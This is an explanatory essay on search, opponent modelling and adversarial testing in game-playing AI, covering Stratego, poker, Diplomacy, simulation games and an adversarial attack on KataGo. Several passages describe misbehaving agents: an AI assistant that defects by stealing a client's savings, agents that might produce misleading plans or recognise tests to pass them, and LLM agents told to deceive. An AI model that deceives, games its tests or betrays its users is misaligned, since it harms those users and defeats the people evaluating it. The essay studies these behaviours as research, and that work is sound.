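Ataraxos uses $\beta = 0.02$. The small term left out above is a second penalty, of strength 0.002, for moving away from a "magnet" that picks a random movable piece and then a random move for it. If the magnet also treats the two moves in the example equally, the better one gets a probability of 71% instead of 73%. The update is a step of magnetic mirror descent, so the search in effect continues the network's training for one decision. The search can take a larger step than training did because it changes only one position's probabilities and has better estimates of the moves' values.

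### What happens without the penalty

Sokota and colleagues measured how changes to the search affect playing strength, using the Elo scale on which chess players are rated.

| Version | Seconds per move | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Network without search | 0.004 | 2095 |
| Full search | 1.26 | 2218 |
| Playouts of 10 moves instead of 40 | 0.46 | 2189 |
| 200 playouts instead of 1,000 | 0.50 | 2189 |
| 200 playouts of 10 moves | 0.26 | 2169 |
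| Network penalty of 0.05 instead of 0.02 | 1.26 | 2160 |
| No magnet penalty | 1.26 | 2174 |
| Beliefs that assume random play | 1.07 | 2148 |
| No network penalty | 1.26 | 1733 |

By the usual Elo formula, the full search should score about 67% against the network alone, but only about 11% without the network penalty. That version still had the magnet penalty, but at 0.002 it was too weak to restrain the search much. If two moves differ in value by 0.02, the search is about 22,000 times as likely to choose the better one.

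Sokota and colleagues explain that the unpenalised search overfits to quirks of the move network, which other opponents do not share. For example, if the network defends badly against a certain attack, that attack will look strong in the playouts, and the program will use it against opponents who defend well. Noise may also contribute. With 20 legal moves, each value is an average over about 50 playouts, so two equally good moves could easily appear to differ by 0.02, and the unpenalised search would then strongly prefer one of them.

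Sokota and colleagues caution that Elo is a flawed measure for Stratego, partly because strong players randomise a lot. This can make the margin between two players smaller than expected from their results against a third. The percentages above are therefore rough, but the 485-point drop is far larger than the statistical uncertainty in the ratings.

### Why small updates are safer

*The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning* (Sokota, Farina and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea behind this search. A designer starts with a training method whose updates tend to improve the policy. The search then estimates the values of the available actions and applies the method's next update at the current position only. Without a penalty, the search chooses the action with the highest estimated value, which works well in games like chess but can fail when players have hidden information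 or act at the same time.

A small cooperative game illustrates the problem. Two partners must go through different doors, and both get 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. Their trained policy picks the left door 60% of the time, so they succeed with probability $2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.48$. Each partner then searches, assuming the other will follow the trained policy. Under that assumption, going right succeeds 60% of the time and going left 40%. Without a penalty, both partners go right and always fail.

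With $\beta = 1$, each picks the left door about 55% of the time, and the chance of success rises to 0.495. With $\beta = 0.5$, it is almost exactly 0.5, the best they can do if they use the same policy and choose independently. With $\beta = 0.2$, both pick the right door too often, and the chance falls to 0.46.

In 2023, Sokota and colleagues proved that small enough updates never make the policy worse in games where all players share the same payoff, provided the trained policy gives every action some probability. The proof assumes exact values, which the search only approaches as it runs more playouts. They also tested different penalty strengths in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Search helped little when the penalty was very strong and could make play worse when the penalty was too weak.

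No such proof exists for adversarial games, so the 2023 paper relies on experiments in which magnetic mirror descent converged reliably. On a scale from 0 to 100, adding search to a policy that moved at random reduced its exploitability from 74 to 50 in a small version of the board game Hex with hidden moves, and from 78 to 50 in a similar version of noughts and crosses. A random policy is easy to improve, though, and longer training without search reduced exploitability to 20 and 15 in the two games. These figures may also be too low, because they depend on how well a trained opponent learned to exploit each policy.

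### Results against people and in other games

Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, over three weeks. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4, a score of 85% counting each draw as half a win. Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and use it again. He also earned $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos later won 38 of 40 games against people attending the 2025 world championship.

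These results do not show how much the search contributed, because the network did not play the same opponents without it. Barrage, the smaller version of Stratego, gives a more direct comparison. The network alone beat Niemeijer by 26 wins to 21 with 3 draws, a score of 55%. With search, it won a second series by 31 to 14 with 5 draws, a score of 67%.

A difference of 12 percentage points between two series of 50 games could easily be due to chance. Niemeijer also had an advantage in the second series, since he had already played 50 games against a similar program. But Sokota and colleagues chose him for that series because he had lost to the network by less than the other two players had, so he may have been lucky in the first series. If he was, the comparison exaggerates the benefit of search.

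The evidence from other games is stronger because each comparison covers thousands of matches. In two-player Hanabi, search by both players raised the share of perfect scores from 69.6% to 77.5%. In the five-player game, the share was 26.8% without search, 39.2% when one player searched and 58.1% when all five did. This increase suggests that the penalty kept the players' policies close enough for them to still understand one another.

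In *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third, the version with search beat the network alone by 0.107 points per deal, with a standard error of 0.012. Search also increased the average margin over the best earlier program from 0.152 to 0.199.

### Exploiting an opponent without becoming exploitable

Ataraxos doesn't try to take advantage of a particular opponent's habits. A program that does so can win more, but it takes a risk if its model of the opponent is wrong. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, describe a way to control that risk, called a *restricted Nash response*. The program assumes that its opponent follows the model with probability $p$ and otherwise plays whatever is worst for the program. In a zero-sum game, it chooses the strategy $\sigma$ that maximises

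$$p\,u(\sigma,\sigma_{\text{model}}) + (1-p)\min_{\sigma'} u(\sigma,\sigma'),$$

where $u$ is the program's expected payoff. With $p = 0$ this is an equilibrium strategy, and with $p = 1$ it is a best response to the model. Johanson and colleagues prove that, for any $p$ above 0, no strategy that is equally safe or safer does better against the model.

Suppose a planner in matching pennies has a model in which the predictor guesses heads 40% of the time. Always playing heads earns 0.2 per round if the model is right and loses 1 per round in the worst case. If the model is right with probability $p$ and the worst case happens otherwise, always playing heads is better than flipping a fair coin, which earns 0 on average, only if $0.2p > 1-p$, which means $p$ must be above 83%.

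The trade-off is better in poker, where Johanson and colleagues found that a program could often become much less exploitable by giving up a little of its winnings against the modelled opponent. They built counter-strategies to seven poker programs and played each one against eight programs, including the one it was designed to beat. The table shows results for three of them, in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who always folds loses 750.

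| Modelled program | Best response: against it | Best response: average over all eight | Restricted response: against it | Restricted response: average over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 |

A near-equilibrium program won 36, 41 and 68 against these three opponents and averaged 56 over all eight, about the same average as the seven restricted responses. Modelling therefore helped only when the program had accurate information about its opponent.

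A program can try to work this out during play. Johanson and colleagues gave one program four restricted responses and had it choose among them according to its results over 1,000 hands. On average, it did better than the near-equilibrium program against two competitors it had no model of. A similar program that chose among best responses did badly against them.

The models came from watching each opponent play one to five million hands, which would be impossible with a person. A designer with less data may know a lot about an opponent's opening bets and almost nothing about its responses to repeated raises, so a single $p$ for the whole game may be too crude. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling) addresses how to exploit an opponent when the data is incomplete or inaccurate.

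The penalty in Ataraxos limits how far search can move the program's probabilities from those of the trained policy, but it does not set a maximum loss. If the trained policy has a weakness, a search that stays close to that policy will probably keep the weakness. Penalising movement away from a known equilibrium strategy would be safer, and researchers have used this method to balance safety against exploitation. But nobody knows an equilibrium strategy for a game as large as Stratego.

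### Staying close to human play

In games that involve cooperation, the program may need to stay close to the way people play. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that self-play can settle on any of a huge number of conventions, of which people may use only a few. For example, a program that learned to communicate entirely by self-play would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

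*Diplomacy* is a game in which seven players give orders to their armies and fleets at the same time and often need each other's support. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they have to infer each other's intentions from their moves. A self-play program called DORA was superhuman in a two-player version but played poorly in the full seven-player game unless the other players were copies of itself.

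*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses the same kind of penalty as Ataraxos, but its reference policy is a network trained to imitate people. Each turn, the program considers up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player, then computes an approximate equilibrium in which every player is penalized for departing from the imitation network.

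With a penalty strength of 0.1, the program predicted human moves as well as the imitation network did and scored 1.4 times as much in games against six copies of that network. With a much weaker penalty of 0.001, it scored about 5% more than search without a penalty and predicted human moves better. One likely reason for the higher score is that the unpenalised search planned for opponents who played differently from the ones it faced.

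Jacob and colleagues found a similar pattern in chess, where Monte Carlo tree search guided by a network is already biased towards the network's policy. A network trained to imitate players rated about 1900 predicted 53.2% of their moves. Adding search raised accuracy to 54.3% at the best setting, but weakening the bias further lowered it to 52.4%. Presumably people also look ahead, so a moderate amount of search makes the network more like them.

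Bakhtin and colleagues used penalised search both to train their program, Diplodocus, and to choose its moves. When Diplodocus simulates a turn, it draws each player's penalty at random from a range to allow for different styles of play. It then chooses its own move with a low penalty. In effect, it looks for a good response to fairly human play, on the assumption that the other players expect it to play that way too.

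Two versions of Diplodocus played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, with one program against six people in each game. They had the two highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games. All players were anonymous, so people had little chance to learn how Diplodocus behaved and adapt to it. A program that relies on a model of human habits could do worse once people know it well.

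### When more search is worth it

The first fraction of a second of search helps most. In the Stratego tests, searching for 0.26 seconds gained 74 Elo points over the network alone. Another second of search gained about 49 more, which is within the margin of error. The network alone is about 65 times faster than the shortest search, which matters if the agent must respond within a few milliseconds or make millions of decisions.

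The search also needs an accurate simulator and a reasonable estimate of the other players' hidden information. Small errors in beliefs may not matter much, since Ataraxos still gained about 50 points from search when its beliefs were calculated as if its opponent had been playing at random. Simulator errors could be worse, because they would distort the value of every move that depends on them.

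If a designer is unsure how strong to make the penalty, too strong is safer than too weak. Raising the penalty from 0.02 to 0.05 weakened Ataraxos by about 58 points, while removing it weakened Ataraxos by 485. The right strength depends on the scale of the payoffs and the accuracy of the value estimates, so a designer should tune it against opponents other than the network used in the simulations.

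Search helps most when the trained policy is weak. In Hanabi, the largest gains came in the five-player game, where the network had the lowest score without search. Tests by Kubicek and colleagues suggested that search can make a policy slightly more exploitable when it is already close to equilibrium, so a designer who cares mainly about the worst case may do better not to add search to such a policy.

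More search time would eventually stop improving Ataraxos's play, because its search imitates a single training update. Sokota and colleagues suggest that a search that keeps improving with more time might draw on knowledge-limited subgame solving, the method used by Obscuro, a program that plays Fog of War chess.

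## Letting others read or simulate the agent

Ataraxos simulates its opponents with a copy of its own network. An opponent that obtained the network could simulate Ataraxos in the same way and look for moves that beat it, so in Stratego a designer has good reason to keep the network secret. But a potential partner may refuse to trust an agent unless they can find out what it will do, and the designer may then gain by letting them read or simulate it.

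### How much a plan gives away

In the Sokoban experiments by Chung and colleagues, seeing MuZero's plan raised the share of fully correct five-move forecasts from 40% to 87%. If errors on each move were independent, accuracy per move would have risen from about 83% to 97%. Forecasts based on the plan can still be wrong because MuZero searches again before every move and can switch to a different plan.

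Another explicit planner, Thinker, learns how to use its model of the environment instead of following a fixed search procedure. Its plans helped predictors about as much as MuZero's did, and more than the internal activations of DRC and IMPALA did. Neither DRC nor IMPALA searches explicitly.

However, an observer who can run the agent can predict it without reading its plans. Chung and colleagues trained a model of the Sokoban environment, ran DRC and IMPALA inside it for five steps, and gave the result to the predictors. The resulting forecasts were more accurate than those based on MuZero's or Thinker's plans. A designer who avoids search to keep an agent unpredictable gains little if others have a copy of the policy and a good simulator.

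When the simulator was poor, predictors that read the agent's plans usually did better than those that ran the agent in the simulator, and their accuracy generally fell less. The poor simulators were a smaller model, an environment that ignored a quarter of the agent's moves at random, and one that displayed the player's position inaccurately. A plan can be informative even if the model behind it gets details wrong, whereas an agent running in a bad simulation meets states it never saw in training and may behave oddly.

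These results come from one single-player puzzle and four training algorithms. The agents always took their most probable move, so the predictors did not have to handle randomness. The agents also had no incentive to mislead anyone. An agent trained against opponents that read its plans might learn to produce misleading plans.

### Paying to simulate the other player

In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study what happens when one player can pay to find out what the other will do. In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings, and a company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. The assistant can cooperate, which earns a profit that Alice and Bobble share, or defect by stealing everything. The table gives payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

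| | Assistant cooperates | Assistant defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice trusts the assistant, Bobble earns more by having it defect. Alice expects this and walks out, so both get nothing.

Now suppose Alice can pay 7 to run the assistant in a sandbox and learn exactly what it will do. She then trusts it if it will cooperate and walks out otherwise. In the equilibrium that uses simulation, both sides randomise. If the assistant always cooperated, Alice could save the 7 by trusting it blindly, and Bobble could then profit from defection.

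Let $d$ be the probability that the assistant defects. Alice must be indifferent between trusting it blindly and simulating it, which means that

$$25(1-d) - 100d = 25(1-d) - 7.$$

The solution is a defection rate of $d = 0.07$. Simulation saves Alice 100 when the assistant is going to defect, so at this rate the expected saving equals the cost of 7. Her expected payoff is $25 \times 0.93 - 7 = 16.25$.

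Bobble must also be indifferent between a cooperating assistant and a defecting one. A cooperating assistant always earns Bobble 25 thousand dollars, because Alice trusts it whether or not she simulates. A defecting assistant earns 150 thousand if Alice trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates. If she trusts blindly with probability $t$, then $25 = 150t$, so $t = 1/6$ and she simulates with probability 5/6. Compared with walking out, Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000.

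If simulation became cheaper, the assistant would defect less often, but Alice would not simulate more often. Her rate of 5/6 only has to offset Bobble's temptation to defect, which does not depend on what simulation costs her. At a cost of 3.5, the assistant would defect 3.5% of the time, and Alice's expected payoff would rise to about 20.6. Above a cost of 20, Alice would do better to walk out.

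The option to simulate does not guarantee trust. If Bobble's assistant defects at least 72% of the time, simulating it is not worth 7 to Alice, so she still walks out without doing so. Bobble then gets nothing whatever the assistant does, so it has no reason to change.

### Who gains from a simulation

Kovařík and colleagues prove that cheap enough simulation makes an outcome possible that is better for both sides whenever the only obstacle is a lack of trust in the simulated player. More precisely, both players must do better when the simulated player can commit to a single action than they do in any equilibrium of the original game. (The proof also needs an assumption about ties.)

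In zero-sum games, only the player doing the simulating can gain from it. In matching pennies, for example, a predictor that can pay a fee to learn which way the planner's coin will land wins every round in which it pays.

Simulation can also help the simulated player and hurt the simulator. In the next game, the simulator chooses the row, and its payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
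| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left is better for the column player whatever the simulator does, so without simulation the simulator answers with Down and gets 2. Free simulation adds another equilibrium, in which the simulator always looks and the column player chooses Right. The simulator's best reply is Up, which earns it only 1, while the column player gets 2. The column player has no reason to switch to Left, because the simulator would see that and play Down. By looking, the simulator lets the other player act as the leader in a Stackelberg game, so it would do better if everyone knew that it couldn't look.

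Simulation can hurt both players when their cooperation depends on a secret. Suppose two people can start a business that earns each of them 100. One of them protects the money with a four-letter password, and the other can try to guess it. A correct guess pays the thief 200 and leaves the victim with −10, while a wrong guess sends the thief to jail. There are 456,976 passwords, so guessing isn't worthwhile and the business goes ahead. If the would-be thief could easily simulate the other person, he could learn the password in advance. The other person would foresee this and refuse to start the business, so neither would earn the 100.

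Kovařík and colleagues also construct a game in which the players profit only if simulation is neither free nor too expensive. For games in general, working out whether simulation would benefit both sides is computationally hard, so a designer may have to examine each case separately.

### Randomness that the simulator cannot predict

Alice's simulation reveals exactly what the assistant will do, unless the assistant uses a source of randomness that she cannot predict. In that case, she can learn only the probabilities of its actions. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, show that this can remove the benefit of simulation.

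In their version of the trust game, cooperation earns each player 20, and defection costs Alice 100 and earns Bob 100. Bob sends a robot to play for him, and Alice can pay 2 to learn the probability $q$ that it will cooperate. Trusting it earns her $20q - 100(1-q) = 120q - 100$ on average, which is positive when $q$ is above $5/6$. After paying for the simulation, she will trust a robot that defects one time in six if she breaks the tie in Bob's favour, so Bob has no reason to send a more reliable one.

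But trusting such a robot earns Alice nothing on average, so she cannot recover the 2 she paid. She therefore stops simulating, and without simulation the only equilibrium is for her to walk out. The paper extends this negative result to every game in which the simulated player sees the other's choice before acting.

The outcome improves if Alice can trust the robot partially. Suppose a safer arrangement earns each player 10 if the robot cooperates, and costs Alice 25 and earns Bob 25 if it defects. It is worth $35q - 25$ to her, which is more than full trust unless

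$$120q - 100 \ge 35q - 25, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q \ge \tfrac{75}{85} \approx 88.2\%.$$

Bob earns more from full trust, so he now has a reason to keep the robot's reliability at 88.2%. At that rate, trusting the robot earns Alice about 5.9 on average, so the gain from simulation can cover its cost.

In the resulting equilibrium, Bob usually sends the 88.2% robot but sometimes sends one that always defects. Alice either simulates the robot and then trusts it fully or walks out, or she trusts it partially without simulating. Simulation saves her 25 when she faces the defecting robot, so she is indifferent between simulating and not simulating when Bob sends that robot $2/25 = 8\%$ of the time. Bob is indifferent between the two robots when she simulates about 31% of the time. On average, Alice gains about 3.4 and Bob about 17.2.

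Unpredictable randomness helps when the agent has a secret to keep. If a business partner picks a password at random, someone simulating the partner who learns only the probabilities finds out nothing useful, so the business can go ahead. In a simple trust game, however, a designer who wants others to trust the agent may have to reveal its random seed or show that it does not randomise. A promise that the agent will always cooperate would not be enough, because the designer would still gain by secretly making it slightly less reliable.

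### Simulations inside simulations

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) consider two agents who watch a simulation of their own interaction before they act. If the simulated agents have no simulation to watch, agents who see one know that they are real and that their choices cannot influence anyone else, so they defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The result changes if the simulated agents also watch a simulation, whose agents watch another, and so on. Each time, the device has a small probability, say 1%, of not running the simulation, which keeps the chain from going on forever. The last agents in the chain act without seeing anything. The agents above them see what they did and then act, and this repeats up the chain. The real agents act last and their actions determine the payoffs, but no agent can tell whether it is real.

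In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3. Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection. When an agent has to act, it has a 1% chance of being the real one, in which case it would get 3 by defecting. Otherwise the agents above it see the defection, everyone defects from then on, and the real agents get 1. Defecting therefore has an expected payoff of $0.01 \times 3 + 0.99 \times 1 = 1.02$, compared with 2 for cooperating.

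Kovarik and colleagues prove that this arrangement is strategically equivalent to playing the game repeatedly without a fixed end, so it supports the same wide range of outcomes, including unfair ones. For example, one agent could threaten to defect unless the other lets itself be exploited whenever the number of nested simulations is divisible by ten. Always defecting also remains an equilibrium.

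All of this requires simulations that the agents cannot distinguish from reality, which may become harder to build as agents become more capable. The simulator also needs the program that the other side will actually run. Kovařík and colleagues (2023) point out that the other side could supply fake source code or change the program after sharing it.

### Programs that read each other's code

In a *program game*, each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's source code before choosing an action. A *program equilibrium*, which Moshe Tennenholtz described in 2004, is a pair of programs where neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

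Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 2. If one player submits it and the other submits anything else, it defects and the other player gets at most 1. But the players must agree beforehand on the exact text, because one renamed variable makes both programs defect.

Later programs check what the other program does instead of how its author wrote it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) analyses one called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DupocBot searches for a mathematical proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. No other program can exploit DupocBot as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

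DupocBot cooperates with a copy of itself if the limit on proof length is large enough. This seems circular, since each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, but it follows from *Löb's theorem*, a result in logic. The theorem states that if a system can prove "if $P$ has a proof, then $P$ is true", then it can prove $P$ itself. Let $P$ be the statement that DupocBot cooperates with its copy. If $P$ has a short enough proof, DupocBot will find it and cooperate, which makes $P$ true. The system can prove this conditional statement, so by a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, it can prove $P$, and both copies cooperate.

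Duclaux and colleagues also show that, in their proof system, DupocBot defects against CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either program produces the other. The same swap turns any proof DupocBot is looking for into a proof of the same length that CupodBot is looking for, so their searches either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate even though CupodBot had proved that it would defect, which is impossible. Both searches therefore fail, and each program takes its default action. CupodBot's is to cooperate, so it gets the worst possible payoff.

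Some pairings remain unsolved. If a program cooperates only because its own search has failed, DupocBot must prove that the search failed, and the proof may be longer than DupocBot's limit. The searches are also far too large to run, so these results describe what the programs would do in principle.

Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 program avoids proofs. With a small probability $\varepsilon$ it cooperates immediately. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. Two such programs simulate each other until one run cooperates immediately, and each earlier run then copies that cooperation. With $\varepsilon = 5\%$, this takes about 20 runs on average.

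Suppose another program cooperates with Oesterheld's with probability $x$. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability $\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)x$, and with the payoffs above the other player earns

$$1 - x + 2\big[\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)x\big] = 1 + 2\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)x.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is below one half, this payoff increases with $x$ and reaches its maximum of 2 when the other program always cooperates. A program that always defects earns 1.1 when $\varepsilon = 5\%$. The programs do not have to match, so this equilibrium is less fragile than Tennenholtz's. However, Kovarik and colleagues note that this approach supports fewer outcomes than their joint simulations.

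### Seeing only part of the other program

Duclaux and colleagues also tested eight simple Prisoner's Dilemma programs, including DupocBot, when each received only a clue about which program it was facing. Each program cooperates if it assigns a high enough probability to facing a program it would cooperate with. The researchers started with random mixtures of these programs and let those with above-average payoffs become more common.

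When programs required 80% confidence, every population ended in mutual defection if the clues removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, and in full cooperation if they removed 48%. When programs required 50% confidence, removing 14% of the uncertainty was enough, while programs that required certainty needed clues that removed all of it. These thresholds apply to clues about programs' behavior, and clues about their code gave different ones. The results depend on the choice of programs and on an assumption about the unsolved pairings. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appeared when clues removed much of the uncertainty, but there was no single threshold.

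Seeing more of a program helps only if the visible part reveals how the program will act. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other sees, equilibria without randomisation have the same outcomes as in the original game. For instance, a record of good behaviour on test inputs provides little reassurance if the program can recognise a test.

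### Language models as readers and writers of programs

Language models can read code without constructing formal proofs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave 12 models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was correct about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. Models made more mistakes on strategies that used randomness.

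This is easier than deciding whether to trust a program. A strategy can cooperate with a harmless opponent and still exploit one whose code shows a weakness. An error rate of 12% can also cause significant losses. In Alice's original trust game, trusting the assistant blindly is worthwhile only if it defects less than 20% of the time.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game against each other. In the Coin Game, players on a grid can collect their own coins or take the other player's. After every ten rounds, each agent saw the other's last program and wrote a new one. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to use deception where it helped.

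The deceptive agents often tried to exploit their opponents and were the only ones to make much use of feints, but they did not do substantially better than them. One deceptive agent wrote a small search-based planner for the Coin Game. The planner listed the agent's possible moves, simulated a greedy reply to each and chose the move with the best result.

The programs read their opponents' code most in the first of ten versions and much less after that. Instead, the agents adapted between versions to what they had seen. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they moved towards simple variants of tit-for-tat, which doesn't require reading the opponent's code. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that access to code made the agents cooperate.

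It also does not show that cooperative agents would outcompete others over time. When the researchers simulated a population in which the more successful types spread, agents told only to maximise their payoff took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. All the agents in these games used the same 2025 model and could see each other's code in full.

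Other researchers use language models to find a best response to a program. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes giving a model the opponent's source code and having it write and repeatedly improve a program to play against that opponent. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses a language model in the population method described earlier, so that each new best response is readable code instead of a neural network. A designer who publishes an agent's code to win partners' trust should expect opponents to use tools like these on it.

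## Testing the agent against opponents that adapt

A designer who expects opponents to study an agent can attack it first to look for the weaknesses they would find. A high win rate against ordinary opponents doesn't rule out such weaknesses, because strength in a game need not be *transitive*: A can beat B, and B can beat C, while C beats A.

Suppose a program wins 95% of its games against ordinary players, who in turn win 90% of their games against a specialist who knows a single trick. Based on these results, the program's Elo rating would be about 890 points above the specialist's, and it would be expected to win 99.4% of their games. However, the specialist uses the trick to beat the program in 97% of them.

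If one opponent in 100 is a specialist, the program wins 94.1% of its games, which is almost the same as 95%. But anyone who wants to beat the program has a reason to learn the specialist's trick. Once half its opponents have learned it, the program wins only 49% of its games.

### From fixed opponents to exact best responses

The easiest test to run uses a fixed pool of opponents. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that in games with hidden information this can reward brittle agents, which exploit those opponents' quirks but are easy to exploit themselves. A public ladder provides a more varied pool. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, report that their agent for a real-time strategy game ranked first in all ten weekly standings over two months. It also beat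 the two strongest human players, by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. The ladder result is weak evidence that the agent is hard to exploit, since most players there probably had little reason to study one opponent. The 256-game series is better evidence because one person had time to look for a weakness.

People look harder for an agent's weaknesses when they know it will not adapt and they gain something by beating it, as in the Stratego match between Ataraxos and Pim Niemeijer. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) describes a similar test with the top two finishers at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention. In each game, one expert played against six copies of the same program, so a score above one-seventh (14.3%) meant that the expert could exploit it. The experts scored 39.1% against an older program, 22.5% against an improved network without search,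 and 5.7% against that network with search added. They played the version with search last with each of the seven countries, so lack of practice probably does not explain the low score. Each figure comes from only 35 games.

A stronger test is to freeze the agent and train a program to beat it, since a program can play far more games than a person. Finbarr Timbers and colleagues did this in *Approximate exploitability* (2020), using an opponent that combines learning with search. The trained opponent's winnings give a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, since a best response would win at least as much.

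This test needs to change when the agent is supposed to cooperate, because an adversary whose only goal is to lower the agent's score can refuse to do its part, which reveals nothing about the agent. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), ordinary adversaries reduced every agent's score to zero in a coin-collecting game by not collecting coins. The paper instead restricts the adversary to behaviour that would make sense with some possible partner. One agent scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with such an adversary, because it relied on the two players always moving around each other clockwise.

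In a small enough game, a designer can compute the best response exactly. The agent's strategy is fixed, so the opponent faces a one-player problem. A program can work backwards from the end of the game, using the agent's action probabilities to weight the possible hidden states at each of the opponent's information sets. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues released such calculations for five large games in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) and used them to compare training methods over more than 7,000 runs. They found that elaborate methods based on populations, averaging or counterfactual regret did no better than simpler policy-gradient training.

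The games in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) are over 10,000 times larger than Leduc hold'em, but the calculation must still visit the whole game tree and keep every information set in memory. It also needs the agent's action probabilities at every information set. A network can compute these quickly, but a program that searches for one second at each of 10 million information sets would take about 116 days on one machine.

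### Local best response in poker

Poker provided an early example of strong programs that were highly exploitable. In the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, the top three programs at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em played every match against each other to a margin of less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand.) In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) tested two of those programs and two earlier ones with a method called *local best response*.

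The method has access to the program's strategy. It starts by treating all the program's possible hands as equally likely and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule after each action. For every bet it considers, it calculates the probability $f$ that the program folds and its own chance $w$ of winning if the program calls and nobody bets again. If the pot holds $P$ chips and there is no earlier bet to match, a bet of $b$ is worth

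$$fP + (1-f)\big[w(P+b) - (1-w)b\big].$$

With a pot of 10, a bet of 10, $f = 0.4$ and $w = 0.45$, the bet is worth 6.1 chips. If checking wins the pot 55% of the time, it is worth 5.5 chips, so the method bets.

The method is crude because it looks only one action ahead, but it plays legal poker, so it cannot win more on average than a perfect best response. It won more than 3 big blinds per hand from each of the four programs, while a player who folds every hand loses only 0.75. Act1 was the least exploitable of the four, although Slumbot had beaten it in the competition.

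The result of local best response depends heavily on how the designer sets it up. Against one program, it won 0.6 big blinds per hand when it could choose among 56 bet sizes from the start, but 5.1 when it waited until the last two betting rounds to use them. A fifth program had a strategy that distinguished every hand but covered only a few bet sizes. Local best response lost 0.54 per hand to this program when restricted to those sizes, though an exact best response under the same restriction won 0.09. It won 2.4 when it used other bet sizes. A designer who ran only the restricted version could easily have thought the program was safe.

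### The attack on KataGo

Local best response relies on rules of thumb about poker, so it does not carry over to Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) instead trained an opponent against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learned by self-play and chooses moves using Monte Carlo tree search guided by a neural network.

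The attacker had *gray-box* access, which means it could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read the network's weights. Those weights stayed fixed throughout. During games, the attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The adversary started with a randomly initialized network and learned only from its own turns in games against KataGo. When it searched, it used KataGo's network to choose KataGo's replies, so it planned against its real opponent instead of a copy of itself. An untrained adversary would lose every game to the full program, so it trained first against early versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones, and then against KataGo with more and more search.

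The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then prohibited KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

Repeating the attack against this defended version produced a different adversary. It leads KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Training the adversary took 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The table shows the adversary's results against KataGo without the passing rule.

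| KataGo's search iterations per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
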